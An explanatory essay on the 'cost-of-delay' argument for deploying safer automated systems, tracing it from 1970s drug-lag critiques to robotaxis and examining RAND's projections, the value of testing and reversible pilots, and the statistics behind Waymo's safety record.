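# The cost-of-delay argument for safer automated systems, from self-driving cars to war planning

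## What the cost-of-delay argument claims

According to the cost-of-delay argument, if an available automated system does dangerous work more safely than people do, then withholding it means that people die whom the system would have saved, and those who withhold it are responsible for those deaths. This applies to a government that does not permit the system, an organisation that does not buy it and a person who does not use it. Self-driving cars are the usual example, because they already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities and because so many people die on the roads. Critics of drug regulation used the same reasoning decades before robotaxis existed, and it applies in principle to weapons and to software that helps commanders plan a war.

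In December 2025 the *New York Times* published an essay by Jonathan Slotkin, a Pennsylvania neurosurgeon who had been studying crash data from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Slotkin called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough". The security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduced the core of the essay in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. In it, Slotkin wrote that more than 39,000 Americans had died in motor vehicle crashes the previous year, and that there was now a "public health imperative" to expand the use of the cars quickly, just as doctors end a trial early when a treatment is clearly working. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, a radio interview from the same month, he compared the toll to losing a full plane every day and complained that people accept recklessness from human drivers but want robots to be perfect.

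In May 2026, as Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reported, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter that 18 other clinicians signed. The signatories asked governments to remove "unwarranted regulatory barriers", pointed to efforts in New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. to block robotaxis, and wrote that the safety data had "reached a threshold we cannot responsibly ignore". They also wanted federal rules requiring every company to report its safety data in a standard form. So far only Waymo publishes enough data for clinicians to judge its safety, and Waymo's own employees wrote the study the letter relies on.

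The economist Veronique de Rugy (2026) began her July column, *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, with a woman in Los Angeles who will get home this year but would not have without self-driving cars. De Rugy wrote that nobody will learn the woman's name and there will be no headline. She then cited the 36,640 Americans who died in traffic crashes in 2025. She blamed trial lawyers and, above all, labor unions for slowing the adoption of self-driving cars. She argued that delay might protect some jobs for a while, but it prolongs the use of a technology that kills tens of thousands of people a year.

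Without self-driving cars, de Rugy's passenger becomes a statistical victim, a person whose death is inferred from a difference in rates and whom nobody can name. An identified victim is a person known to have died in a particular event. The distinction is not quite as clear for road deaths, because all 36,640 of the dead had names, but nobody can tell which of them would be alive if a machine had been driving. When a robotaxi kills someone, people know who died, where it happened and which company to sue.

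### Where the argument comes from

The best-known statement of the argument about cars comes from Mark Rosekind, who then ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. He spoke to a symposium of engineers and officials in San Francisco on 20 July 2016. According to the transcript, NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), he said that there had been 35,200 road deaths in the previous year and that 94 percent of crashes could be traced to a human choice or error. He then said, in a line often repeated since, "If we wait for perfect, we'll be waiting for a very, very long time," and asked how many deaths the technology could have prevented during such a wait. People less often quote what he said next, which was that matching human drivers was not good enough. He said the machines had to be "much safer", and asked whether that meant two, five or ten times.

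In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Elon Musk (2016) defended Tesla's decision to sell Autopilot, a system that drives part of the time under a human driver's supervision. Musk wrote that Autopilot, when used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" out of fear of bad press or legal liability. He cited a national rate of one death every 89 million miles and said that Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice that distance. At the national rate, about two deaths would be expected over that distance, which is far too few to show whether a system halves the risk or leaves it unchanged.

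Three months later Musk went further, telling reporters on a press call that they wrote about Autopilot crashes but neglected the 1.2 million people who die each year in human-driven cars. The Independent's *Elon Musk warns that people thinking negatively about self-driving cars could kill* quotes him as saying that if a negative article dissuades people from using an autonomous vehicle, "you're killing people". According to the magazine Inverse, he had just accepted Tesla's responsibility for crashes caused by faults "endemic to our design". He thus defined the maker's responsibility narrowly and the critic's very broadly. Patrick George and Michael Ballaban of the car site Jalopnik called his outlook "an abdication of responsibility".

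American critics of drug regulation had made the same argument in the 1970s. Thalidomide, a sedative that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept off the American market, caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies worldwide. In response, Congress in 1962 required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published a study of the law's effects in 1973. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new chemical compounds reaching the market from 41 a year to 16, and that consumers lost about as much as they would from a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

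That loss is in money, and Peltzman was far more tentative about lives. The political scientist David Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that Peltzman thought the law had so far neither made drugs significantly safer nor held up any extraordinary advance, though he suspected that Americans would gain by accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in exchange for faster progress. Others also helped start the quarrel. By the time a Senate subcommittee took up Peltzman's work in early 1973, a Dr. Dripps had accused the FDA of creating a "drug lag", and Milton Friedman had publicised Peltzman's findings in a *Newsweek* column, which the magazine Reason dates to 8 January of that year.

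The pharmacologist William Wardell did the most to bring deaths into the debate. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the two countries over the decade to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping drug, reached American patients five years after British ones. According to Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died in the interval from the more dangerous drugs they took instead. By the end of the 1970s Wardell, in *Rx*, was warning that patients "will die who might live". In November 1981 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headlined "100,000 Killed" about the FDA's slowness.

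### Five premises

Robotaxi campaigners and drug-lag critics rely on the same five premises, though they rarely state them all.

1. The machine is safer than the baseline.
2. The evidence shows that it is.
3. The advantage survives wide use.
4. No other available measure would save the same lives sooner.
5. Those who withhold the machine are answerable for the difference.

Whoever compares a machine with humans has to choose a baseline, which is the human performance the machine must beat. It could be the average American driver, the average driver on the same streets, or a sober and attentive driver in a new car. A machine may well be safer than the average driver but less safe than the sober one. They also have to choose the exposure, which is the amount of activity over which they count the harm, such as miles driven or decisions taken. Deaths per mile and deaths per inhabitant can rank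 the same two transport systems differently. Musk's figure of 89 million miles covered all roads and cars of all ages in the country, whereas Autopilot ran only in recent Teslas with a driver watching. A fair comparison uses the same streets, kind of harm and counting method for both the machine and the humans.

Whether a product is safer is a separate question from whether anyone knows it is. At the 1973 hearings on drug regulation, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman said he was no pharmacologist but mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, the policy analyst Dale Gieringer (1985) included practolol in a table of the period's worst drug accidents, with about 1,000 casualties in Britain. Anyone calculating the cost of delay in 1973 would have counted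 practolol as a lost benefit. For cars, the evidence has to come from enough miles to capture events as rare as deaths, and it has to apply to the software version being released.

A safety record comes from a small fleet in chosen cities, but the forecast is about a large fleet driving almost everywhere. The premise holds only if later cars do as well as the early ones on roads where the early ones never drove, people keep travelling roughly as they did before, and any way the whole fleet could fail would already have shown up in a few hundred cars.

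The transport writer David Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, lists several alternatives to robotaxis that already have a record of reducing crashes: devices that stop a driver from speeding, limits on the size of pickups and SUVs, traffic cameras, protected bike lanes, and more buses and trains. Nelson had made a similar point about medicines when he asked the FDA whether any foreign drug had "no viable alternative" at home. How much these alternatives weaken the cost-of-delay argument depends on whether they compete with robotaxis. Zipper grants that a city can slow its traffic and admit robotaxis too. In that case, a city that refused robotaxis would still lose any safety benefit they would have added, though that benefit would be smaller on calmer streets. But he worries that officials who expect the technology to solve the problem will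 put off the cheap and unpopular fixes. If he is right, the measures do compete, and the lives that robotaxis save have to be weighed against those that the postponed measures would have saved.

Answerability is a moral premise that crash data cannot establish. It requires at least that the person could have released the machine, had good reason to believe it was safe, and had no duty weighty enough to justify holding back. A regulator with the power to approve the machine clearly meets the first condition. A union that lobbies the regulator is one step removed. The journalist in Musk's example is even further removed, because the article contributes to a crash only if it persuades a reader not to use the machine and the machine would have avoided that crash. A journalist who accurately reports a real defect also has a duty to do so.

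### The basic formula

*The New Republic* describes robotaxi enthusiasts as offering "a straightforward moral arithmetic", in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. The arithmetic is indeed short:

lives lost = (human death rate − machine death rate) × exposure × time

Suppose that human driving causes 10 deaths per billion miles, which is close to the American rate that Musk cited, and that machine driving would cause 2. The machines would replace human drivers for 100 billion miles a year, but a government delays them for three years. The delay leads to (10 − 2) × 100 × 3, or 2,400, additional deaths. If the machines' true rate is 8, the same delay leads to 600 additional deaths. If it is 12, the result is −600, meaning the delay saves 600 lives. The result depends on the difference between the two rates, and nobody can measure the machines' rate well until they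 have driven a great deal.

Gieringer used the simplest form of the formula, in which a one-year delay to a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year causes 1,000 deaths. He applied it to timolol, which the FDA approved for preventing second heart attacks in November 1981, seven months after the publication of the study that proved its value. The FDA estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so Gieringer calculated that the seven-month delay caused about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. For all new drugs together, with approval times of 8 to 19 months, he estimated 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. He acknowledged that the calculation is weak because it counts each month of delay in approval as a month of delay in use, yet drugs for high blood pressure were on sale for more than a decade before a public education campaign got patients to take them. Doctors could also legally have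 prescribed a related drug that was on sale before timolol was approved, although few were willing to do so for an unapproved purpose.

Large totals come from the exposure figure. *Please let the robots have this one*, published in the magazine *The Argument*, calculates that an 80 percent cut in American traffic deaths would save more than 31,000 lives a year. That would require machines to drive every mile that Americans now drive, in snow and on country roads as well as in San Francisco. The exposure in the formula should be the number of miles that a particular decision holds back. If a city council kept out a fleet that would have driven 100 million miles a year, its refusal would result in 0.8 more deaths a year at the rates in the example above. That loss matters, and the losses from many councils' decisions can add up to a great deal, but it is far smaller than 31,000.

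The formula also has only one term for exposure, which is correct only if machines drive exactly as many miles as people would have. Let E be the miles people drive now and E′ the miles travelled once machines have replaced them. The yearly saving is then human rate × E − machine rate × E′, and it falls to zero when E′/E equals the human rate divided by the machine rate. Zipper's example is a machine 20 percent safer than human drivers that expands total driving by 30 percent. Since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, crashes rise by 4 percent. A machine 20 percent safer stops reducing crashes once driving grows by 25 percent, while one five times as safe would still reduce them if driving quadrupled. Rosekind's demand for a large margin therefore looks wiser than his best-known line.

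### Costing lives and killing

People use the cost-of-delay argument to make two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weak claim is that delay costs lives. It is a forecast, or afterwards an estimate, of how many more people die if a system arrives later, and it can be true even when nobody is at fault. Rosekind asked about this claim, and the RAND Corporation's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) answered his question with simulated futures. The strong claim is that delay kills. It assigns blame, so it needs all five premises, including answerability. Musk made this claim outright. Slotkin and Topol come close to it when they write of data that one cannot "responsibly ignore", which implies that anyone who ignores the data is irresponsible. De Rugy blames the unions for the delay, but she writes that the old technology kills, not the delay.

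Writers easily move from one claim to the other. *The Economist* concluded that robotaxis "are almost certainly saving lives". Zipper, who rejects the reasoning, wrote that it implies regulations hindering them are "effectively killing people". In medicine, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* opens its case that regulatory delay "kills people" with Peltzman's study, which mainly estimated consumers' losses, measured in money.

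Frances Kelsey's case shows why the step needs its own argument. Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked thalidomide because its maker had tested it inadequately, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it. Had the drug turned out to be harmless and useful, the same decision on the same evidence would have kept it from patients who needed it, and the weak claim would have been true. It would still be odd to say that she had killed anyone. Blame depends on what a person knew and was obliged to do at the time, which the formula leaves out.

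People who make the strong claim are complaining about a real imbalance. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, said that Congress had held too many hearings on drug approvals to count, but that his agency could not find one in its history on a failure to approve a drug. Congress holds hearings about identified victims rather than statistical ones, so an official who wants a quiet career will wait. Calling the waiting "killing" can give the people it harms some political weight. That may be a useful corrective, but it encourages listeners to skip the question of whether waiting was reasonable.

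Finally, withholding a system differs from overriding one. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, withheld a system when he let Waymo's testing permit expire in 2026. That decision covered every trip the cars would have made, so average rates are the right tool for estimating its consequences. In an override, a person rejects a particular output of a system already in use in favour of their own choice, as when a safety driver takes the wheel because the car seems about to turn into a closed street. Average rates are not enough to judge overrides, because people object when they notice something wrong. A machine that is right 99 times in 100 may be wrong in most of the cases where an attentive human objects. Estimating the harm from overrides would require comparing human and machine on those disputed cases alone.

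## Estimating what waiting costs and what it buys

Estimating the deaths caused by a delay requires comparing how many people would die if the machine arrived early with how many would die if it arrived late. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, did this for self-driving cars in 2017, and theirs is still the main attempt. They wanted to answer Rosekind's question about how many people would die because of a wait for perfection. But waiting can also save lives if people use the time to discover that a machine is dangerous before it is widely used. Economists have worked out when that benefit outweighs the harm of waiting.

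### The RAND model

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates how many people would die on American roads each year with and without automated cars, based on the user's own assumptions about the future. Users specify how fast travel would grow without automated cars and how much safer ordinary cars would become. They also specify when automated cars go on sale, how quickly and how widely these cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, how much extra driving they cause, and whether owners can upgrade old ones to the standard of new ones.

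In simplified form, the calculation for any one year is:

deaths = total miles × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

Here s is the share of miles that automated cars drive, h is the death rate per mile with human drivers, and a is the rate with automated cars. The lives saved in that year are the deaths in a future without automated cars minus this figure. The basic cost-of-delay formula holds both death rates fixed. In RAND's version, they change over time at a pace the user chooses. The model does not calculate a from s, but Kalra and Groves expected the cars to improve faster once they were widely used, because they would learn from the extra miles.

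In *The Enemy of Good*, published alongside the model, Kalra and Groves compared three policies, which would let people buy automated cars once they were 10, 75, or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. In most of the 500 scenarios they examined, the 10 percent policy saved more lives in the short term. In the long term, waiting led to about as many deaths as early release in the best case and more than half a million additional deaths in the worst.

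RAND published two cases in detail. In the first, Americans can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver. Most buyers are wary, and the cars take 40 years to reach 80 percent of all miles driven. But they improve quickly, and by 2035 they are about 90 percent safer than today's drivers. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second case, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars go on sale only in 2040. They then spread faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first case.

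The first self-driving cars contribute very little to these totals. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10 percent safer drove 5 percent of the miles, they would save 0.05 × 0.10 × 37,000, or 185 lives a year. If cars that were 90 percent safer drove 80 percent of the miles, they would save about 26,600 a year. RAND's case for early release therefore depends mostly on later decades, when the cars would be better and more common than if they had started late. Campaigners tend to picture a more immediate effect, with people dying in each month of delay whom the cars would have saved that month.

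### What the estimate takes for granted

The agreement among the 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 10 percent policy defines the cars as safer than the average driver on the day they go on sale. The first two premises of the cost-of-delay argument therefore hold in every scenario. If a machine starts out safer than people and keeps improving, releasing it sooner will nearly always save lives, unless it leads to much more driving. Kalra and Groves varied the size of the benefit, but they did not examine what happens if the regulator is wrong about whether the cars are safer than people.

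They also assumed that the cars learn mainly by driving on the road. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told a congressional subcommittee that the software depends largely on driving experience, so more miles and more varied driving should bring faster progress. She compared the cars to teenagers, who need practice to become good drivers and endanger other people while they get it. She acknowledged that some policymakers might accept cars that drive worse than the average human if early deployment improved them quickly.

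A lot depends on how fast the cars would improve without early release. In RAND's two cases, cars become 90 percent safer by 2035 with early release, but without it they reach that standard and go on sale only in 2040. If developers could instead go from 10 to 90 percent in three years of private testing, waiting would mean forgoing three years of sales to a few early adopters, which by the rough sum above means several hundred more deaths. Kalra and Groves accept that such rapid progress would make the two policies about equal, but they call it "implausible".

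Experience since then supports them only in part. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg figures that put Waymo's fleet at a little over 3,600 cars in September 2026. If those cars are as safe as Slotkin and his fellow clinicians believe, Waymo achieved that safety with a few thousand vehicles in chosen cities, without selling millions to households. But it also needed public roads and many years, so its record does not show that developers can learn quickly in private.

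A rule that allows cars on the road once they are 10 percent better than the average driver also requires a way to tell when a car has reached that level. Kalra told Congress that there was no proven, practical way to find out before widespread use, since a test fleet might have to drive hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles. In *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, a news story reposted by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, she acknowledged that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety". Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that traditional federal vehicle safety standards do not cover automated driving systems. In July 2025, manufacturers still disagreed about design standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*.

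The safety engineer Philip Koopman notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list, that every software update may invalidate the experience gathered before it. This is a further problem for learning by deployment, because the more often the software changes, the sooner evidence about the cars goes out of date.

Suppose regulators approve a car they believe is 10 percent safer than a human driver, but it is actually 10 percent more dangerous. It would kill 185 extra people a year if it drove 5 percent of miles, and almost 3,000 if it drove 80 percent. The mistake does far less damage if somebody notices it while the fleet is small and can still take the cars off the road.

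Finally, the model assumes that the public will put up with early crashes. Kalra doubted this and warned, in RAND's account, that a backlash against a crash by even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and lead to "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She concluded that the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The full report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), likewise recommends a "middle ground". That is a large concession, because the case for a middle ground comes entirely from public reactions, which the model leaves out.

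RAND's two cases can be used to estimate roughly how serious a backlash would have to be to overturn its conclusion. Suppose early release carries some risk of a shocking crash that leads the country to ban the cars until 2070, before they have saved anyone, while waiting until 2040 carries no such risk. Waiting saves 580,000 lives, or 53 percent of the 1.1 million that early release saves if there is no ban, so early release still saves more lives on average as long as the chance of a ban is below about 47 percent. If the backlash only postponed the cars until 2040, early release would do no worse than waiting. A backlash would therefore have to be both likely and very long to change RAND's result.

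The clearest real example was milder than that. In 2018 a car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the death slowed the commercialisation of self-driving cars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*. Federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber and weaknesses in regulation. Other companies carried on. Nobody had shown that Uber's car was safer than a human driver, so the case is weak evidence of how people would treat a car that was. Some wariness persists. The road-safety campaigner Cathy Chase told Congress about a December 2024 poll in which people worried about driverless cars and trucks as well as speeding and drunk driving.

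RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND stated that neither he nor those companies influenced the work, which it funded from gifts and its own income. This family tie gives little reason to distrust the arithmetic, since anyone can change the inputs and rerun the model. It is more relevant to judgments, such as whether rapid progress without wide deployment is implausible.

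### How the forecast has fared

Kalra (2015), in *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect*, expected some carmakers to have vehicles on the road by 2020 that could drive themselves at least some of the time. RAND's first case assumed much more, with households buying highly automated cars that were already safer than the average driver. This did not happen. Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, reviewed predictions made up to September 2022 by companies, governments and researchers. Companies had been the most optimistic, but none of the timelines for mass deployment, from any group, had come true.

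By September 2026 Waymo was running a ride-hailing service in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California that month (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Many people now use the service, but they hire the cars by the trip, whereas RAND imagined households buying them. In 2017 developers wanted permission to sell up to 100,000 cars a year under each exemption from federal safety standards, but nine years later Waymo's whole fleet had fewer than 5,000 cars.

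RAND's figure of 1.1 million lives is a 2017 projection that assumed a 2020 start, which never happened, so it is not a count of people who have died because of regulators. No carmaker had a car ready in 2020 that met RAND's description and that a government was refusing to allow. Agrawal and colleagues found that most states had passed laws to prepare for the cars. Many people in the industry regarded regulation as the largest barrier, partly because the rules differed from state to state, but their review also lists the high cost of the technology and public distrust. The estimated loss of 520,000 lives would result from a rule requiring near-perfection, which the United States never adopted.

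### What waiting can buy

Suppose a new system has an 80 percent chance of working well and saving 100 lives a year, and a 20 percent chance of having a hidden flaw that causes 300 additional deaths a year. On average it saves 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 lives a year. Someone who looked only at that average would release it at once.

This comparison covers three policies over ten years. Under the first, the government releases the system and can never withdraw it. Under the second, it spends a year on tests that show for certain whether the system works, and releases it only if it does. Under the third, it releases the system immediately, learns from a year of use whether it works, and withdraws it if it is flawed.

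| Policy | Expected lives saved in year 1 | Expected lives saved in years 2 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, irreversibly | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 0 | 720 | 720 |
| Release now, withdraw if flawed | 20 | 720 | 740 |

The figure of 720 is 0.8 × 100 × 9, because the system runs for the last nine years only if it is good. Compared with irreversible release, the year of testing loses 20 expected lives, which is the loss described by the cost-of-delay argument. But it also removes a 20 percent chance of nine years at 300 deaths a year, which saves 540 expected lives. Testing would still be better than irreversible release if it took any time up to seven and a half years.

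If the government can withdraw the system, though, testing first has no advantage and loses the 20 lives that the system would save on average in the first year. The cost-of-delay argument is right in this case, but only by a small margin. If withdrawal takes more than four months after the flaw is discovered, the extra deaths outweigh the 20 lives saved, and testing first does better. Easy withdrawal could also lead the government to remove a good system after one shocking accident. If immediate release carries even a 3 percent chance of that mistake at the end of the first year, and testing first would prevent it, testing first is again the better choice.

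Waiting is no use if nobody learns anything from it. If a government does nothing for a year and then releases the system irreversibly, it saves 180 expected lives, 20 fewer than if it had acted at once. The decision therefore depends on whether people can reverse the deployment and whether they can learn what they need to know without deploying.

The economist Joshua Gans reached a more general version of this result. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers a technology that brings a benefit b in each of two periods but may also do damage d, which is larger than b. The probability that it is harmful is µ, and δ is the weight that society gives to the second period. If only full use reveals the harm and society can reverse the adoption, then a full launch is worthwhile when:

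(b − µd) + δ(1 − µ)b > 0

The first term is the expected result while people are learning whether the technology is harmless, and the second is the later benefit if it is. The first term can be negative while the sum is positive, so a launch may be justified even when the technology is expected to do more harm than good at first. In the example above, suppose the chance of a flaw is 30 percent instead of 20. The system would then lose an average of 20 lives a year. Releasing it irreversibly would lose an expected 200 lives over ten years, and never releasing it would save none. Releasing it for a year and then withdrawing it if flawed would save an expected 610, because a 70 percent chance of saving 100 lives a year for the next nine years outweighs the expected loss of 20 in the first.

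The conclusion changes when society cannot reverse adoption. Someone who expects the technology to do more good than harm then has a reason to hold back or start small, because full use would lock in any harm it revealed. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, nobody needs to deploy the technology to learn about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the risks over time, and finds that it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

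The value of waiting depends on uncertainty as well as the average outcome. Suppose the good version of the system saved 150 lives a year and the flawed one caused 500 deaths. The average would still be 20 lives saved a year, and irreversible release would still save 200 over ten years, but testing for a year first would now save 1,080. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) contains a general proof that, for companies adopting AI, greater uncertainty raises the value of delaying an irreversible deployment. It can also raise the value of a pilot with limited losses, so uncertainty is a poor reason to do nothing at all.

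Robotaxis are fairly easy to withdraw while there are few of them. One company controls the fleet and can park it, and New York ended Waymo's testing by letting a permit expire. Withdrawal would be harder if machines drove 80 percent of American miles. Many households would have sold their cars, many taxi and bus drivers would have found other work, and a sudden withdrawal would strand much of the country. The privately owned cars in RAND's scenarios would be harder to recall from the start. A government that relies on being able to withdraw automated cars has to find their faults before the fleet grows that large.

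### Between release and refusal

A small pilot gives up a little expected benefit to avoid a large loss. Suppose the government in the example releases the system at a tenth of full scale, and a year is still enough to reveal whether it is flawed. The expected saving over ten years is 722 lives, 18 fewer than with full release and withdrawal if the system proves flawed. But a flawed system kills 30 people in the first year instead of 300. A pilot may take too long to reveal a flaw, however, and each extra year at a tenth of full scale reduces the expected saving by 78 lives. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this risk by making the chance of learning anything depend on the number of users. A pilot with a few hundred cars will soon show whether they block fire engines or brake for no reason, but deaths are so rare that it might run for years without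 showing whether the cars kill more people than human drivers do.

Staged permits let a government increase the number of vehicles as evidence comes in. Kalra proposed this approach to Congress in 2017, when a manufacturer could sell no more than 2,500 vehicles a year under each federal safety exemption. Developers wanted the limit raised to 100,000. She thought it risky to go straight to that number, and suggested a smaller one first, with a higher cap once deployment had shown the cars to be safe. She would also have accepted a lower safety threshold for trials in controlled settings than for general sale, much as a learner's permit lets a new driver practise under restrictions.

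Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a similar two-stage policy for AI. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial, and after a trial it decides between wider release and withdrawal. They recommend this because developers tend to be more optimistic about risks than the rest of society, and a regulator cannot see what developers really believe. They note that American and German authorities already run trial programmes of this kind for autonomous vehicles.

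A regulator can also limit how fast a fleet grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study technologies that nobody can scale back once they have spread. They distinguish learning by doing, which comes from using more of the technology, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. For example, adding a thousand cars in July will not show how the fleet performs in January. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on growth in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives from either source. A company may still grow more slowly than the cap allows. They prove that, in their model, such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and even if it cares less than society does about the harm.

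Waymo already expands in steps, by area and by group of customers. In San Diego, it began gradually opening the service in September 2026 to people who had signed up. On 14 October it let anyone there hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). By the end of the month, San Diego was one of five areas where the company was adding a total of nearly 250 square miles (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Limiting the area keeps the cars on streets like those where they have already driven and reduces how many people a new fault can hurt. But evidence from one city may not apply to the next. A company that chooses its own pace also has a commercial reason to hurry, and a public limit would restrain it.

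In shadow testing, an automated system records what it would have done while a human stays in control, so the test exposes nobody to the machine's decisions. In a car, the software processes camera images as a person drives and works out when it would brake or turn. Engineers then examine the moments when its choices differed from the driver's. This can reveal a dangerous fault, such as failing to detect cyclists at dusk, before it hurts anyone. It also gives engineers a record of individual cases to study, which average crash rates do not provide.

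The main limit of shadow testing is that only the human's choice affects what happens. If the driver brakes and the software would have swerved, the recording cannot show whether the swerve would have ended in a crash. Engineers have to simulate that, including how other drivers would have reacted. Gans makes a related point about laboratory tests, which can reveal a technology's direct effects but may miss how people change their behaviour once it is in general use. For example, pedestrians may step out more boldly in front of cars that they know will stop, and no shadow test would reveal that. Shadow testing works better when the outcome does not depend on whose answer is acted on. Tomorrow's weather, for instance, will show whether a software forecast was right even if nobody acts on it.

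## Whether the machine has been shown to be safer

A car's record on public roads is better evidence of its safety than a shadow test, because it includes the results of the car's decisions. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without a human at the wheel for researchers to compare them with human drivers in the same cities. They are involved in far fewer crashes that injure people, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Deaths are harder to compare because someone dies on American roads only about once in every 90 million miles of driving, so a machine no safer than a human driver could go tens of millions of miles without killing anyone.

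### How many miles are enough

In 2016, a year before Kalra's work with Groves, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. They started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Call that rate r. A fleet with the same rate has a probability of about e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death. To be 95 percent confident that a fleet's true rate is below r, researchers need a distance at which a fleet with rate r would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

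e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

The figure of 275 million miles holds only if nobody dies. One death raises the distance required to about 435 million miles, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers could quite easily have just one death in 275 million miles.

Proving a modest improvement takes far longer. Suppose a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The fleet's actual count would typically vary by six or seven deaths either way by chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck with 95 percent confidence. The fleet would have no better than an even chance of passing that test, since bad luck could easily push its count above 43. Kalra and Paddock found that it would need more than 11 billion miles for an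 80 percent chance of passing, or 215 billion if it were only 5 percent safer.

These distances make it hard to apply RAND's policy of releasing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver. By the same formula, confirming a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reported in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 51 billion miles would take more than two centuries.

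Detecting an improvement takes much less driving when the event is common or the improvement is large. Police reports record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20 percent improvement in that rate would take 161 million miles, a distance Waymo has passed.

### Waymo's record

In September 2026, Waymo announced results for the 271.3 million driverless miles it had logged through June in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta (Waymo 2026). The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

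| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but it is far below the 58 expected under the benchmark. If Waymo's cars had a true average of nine serious crashes over that distance, they would have three or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. If the benchmark is correct, the true reduction is therefore almost certainly between 85 and 99 percent.

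The results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, so a count of zero is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer there. The evidence from Atlanta is weaker because human drivers would have had only about two, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

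Waymo's researchers derive the expected counts from a benchmark based on police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because they want to measure how often any one driver is involved in a crash, and a single crash can involve two human drivers. They then weight the human crash rates by location, so that districts where Waymo drives more count for more.

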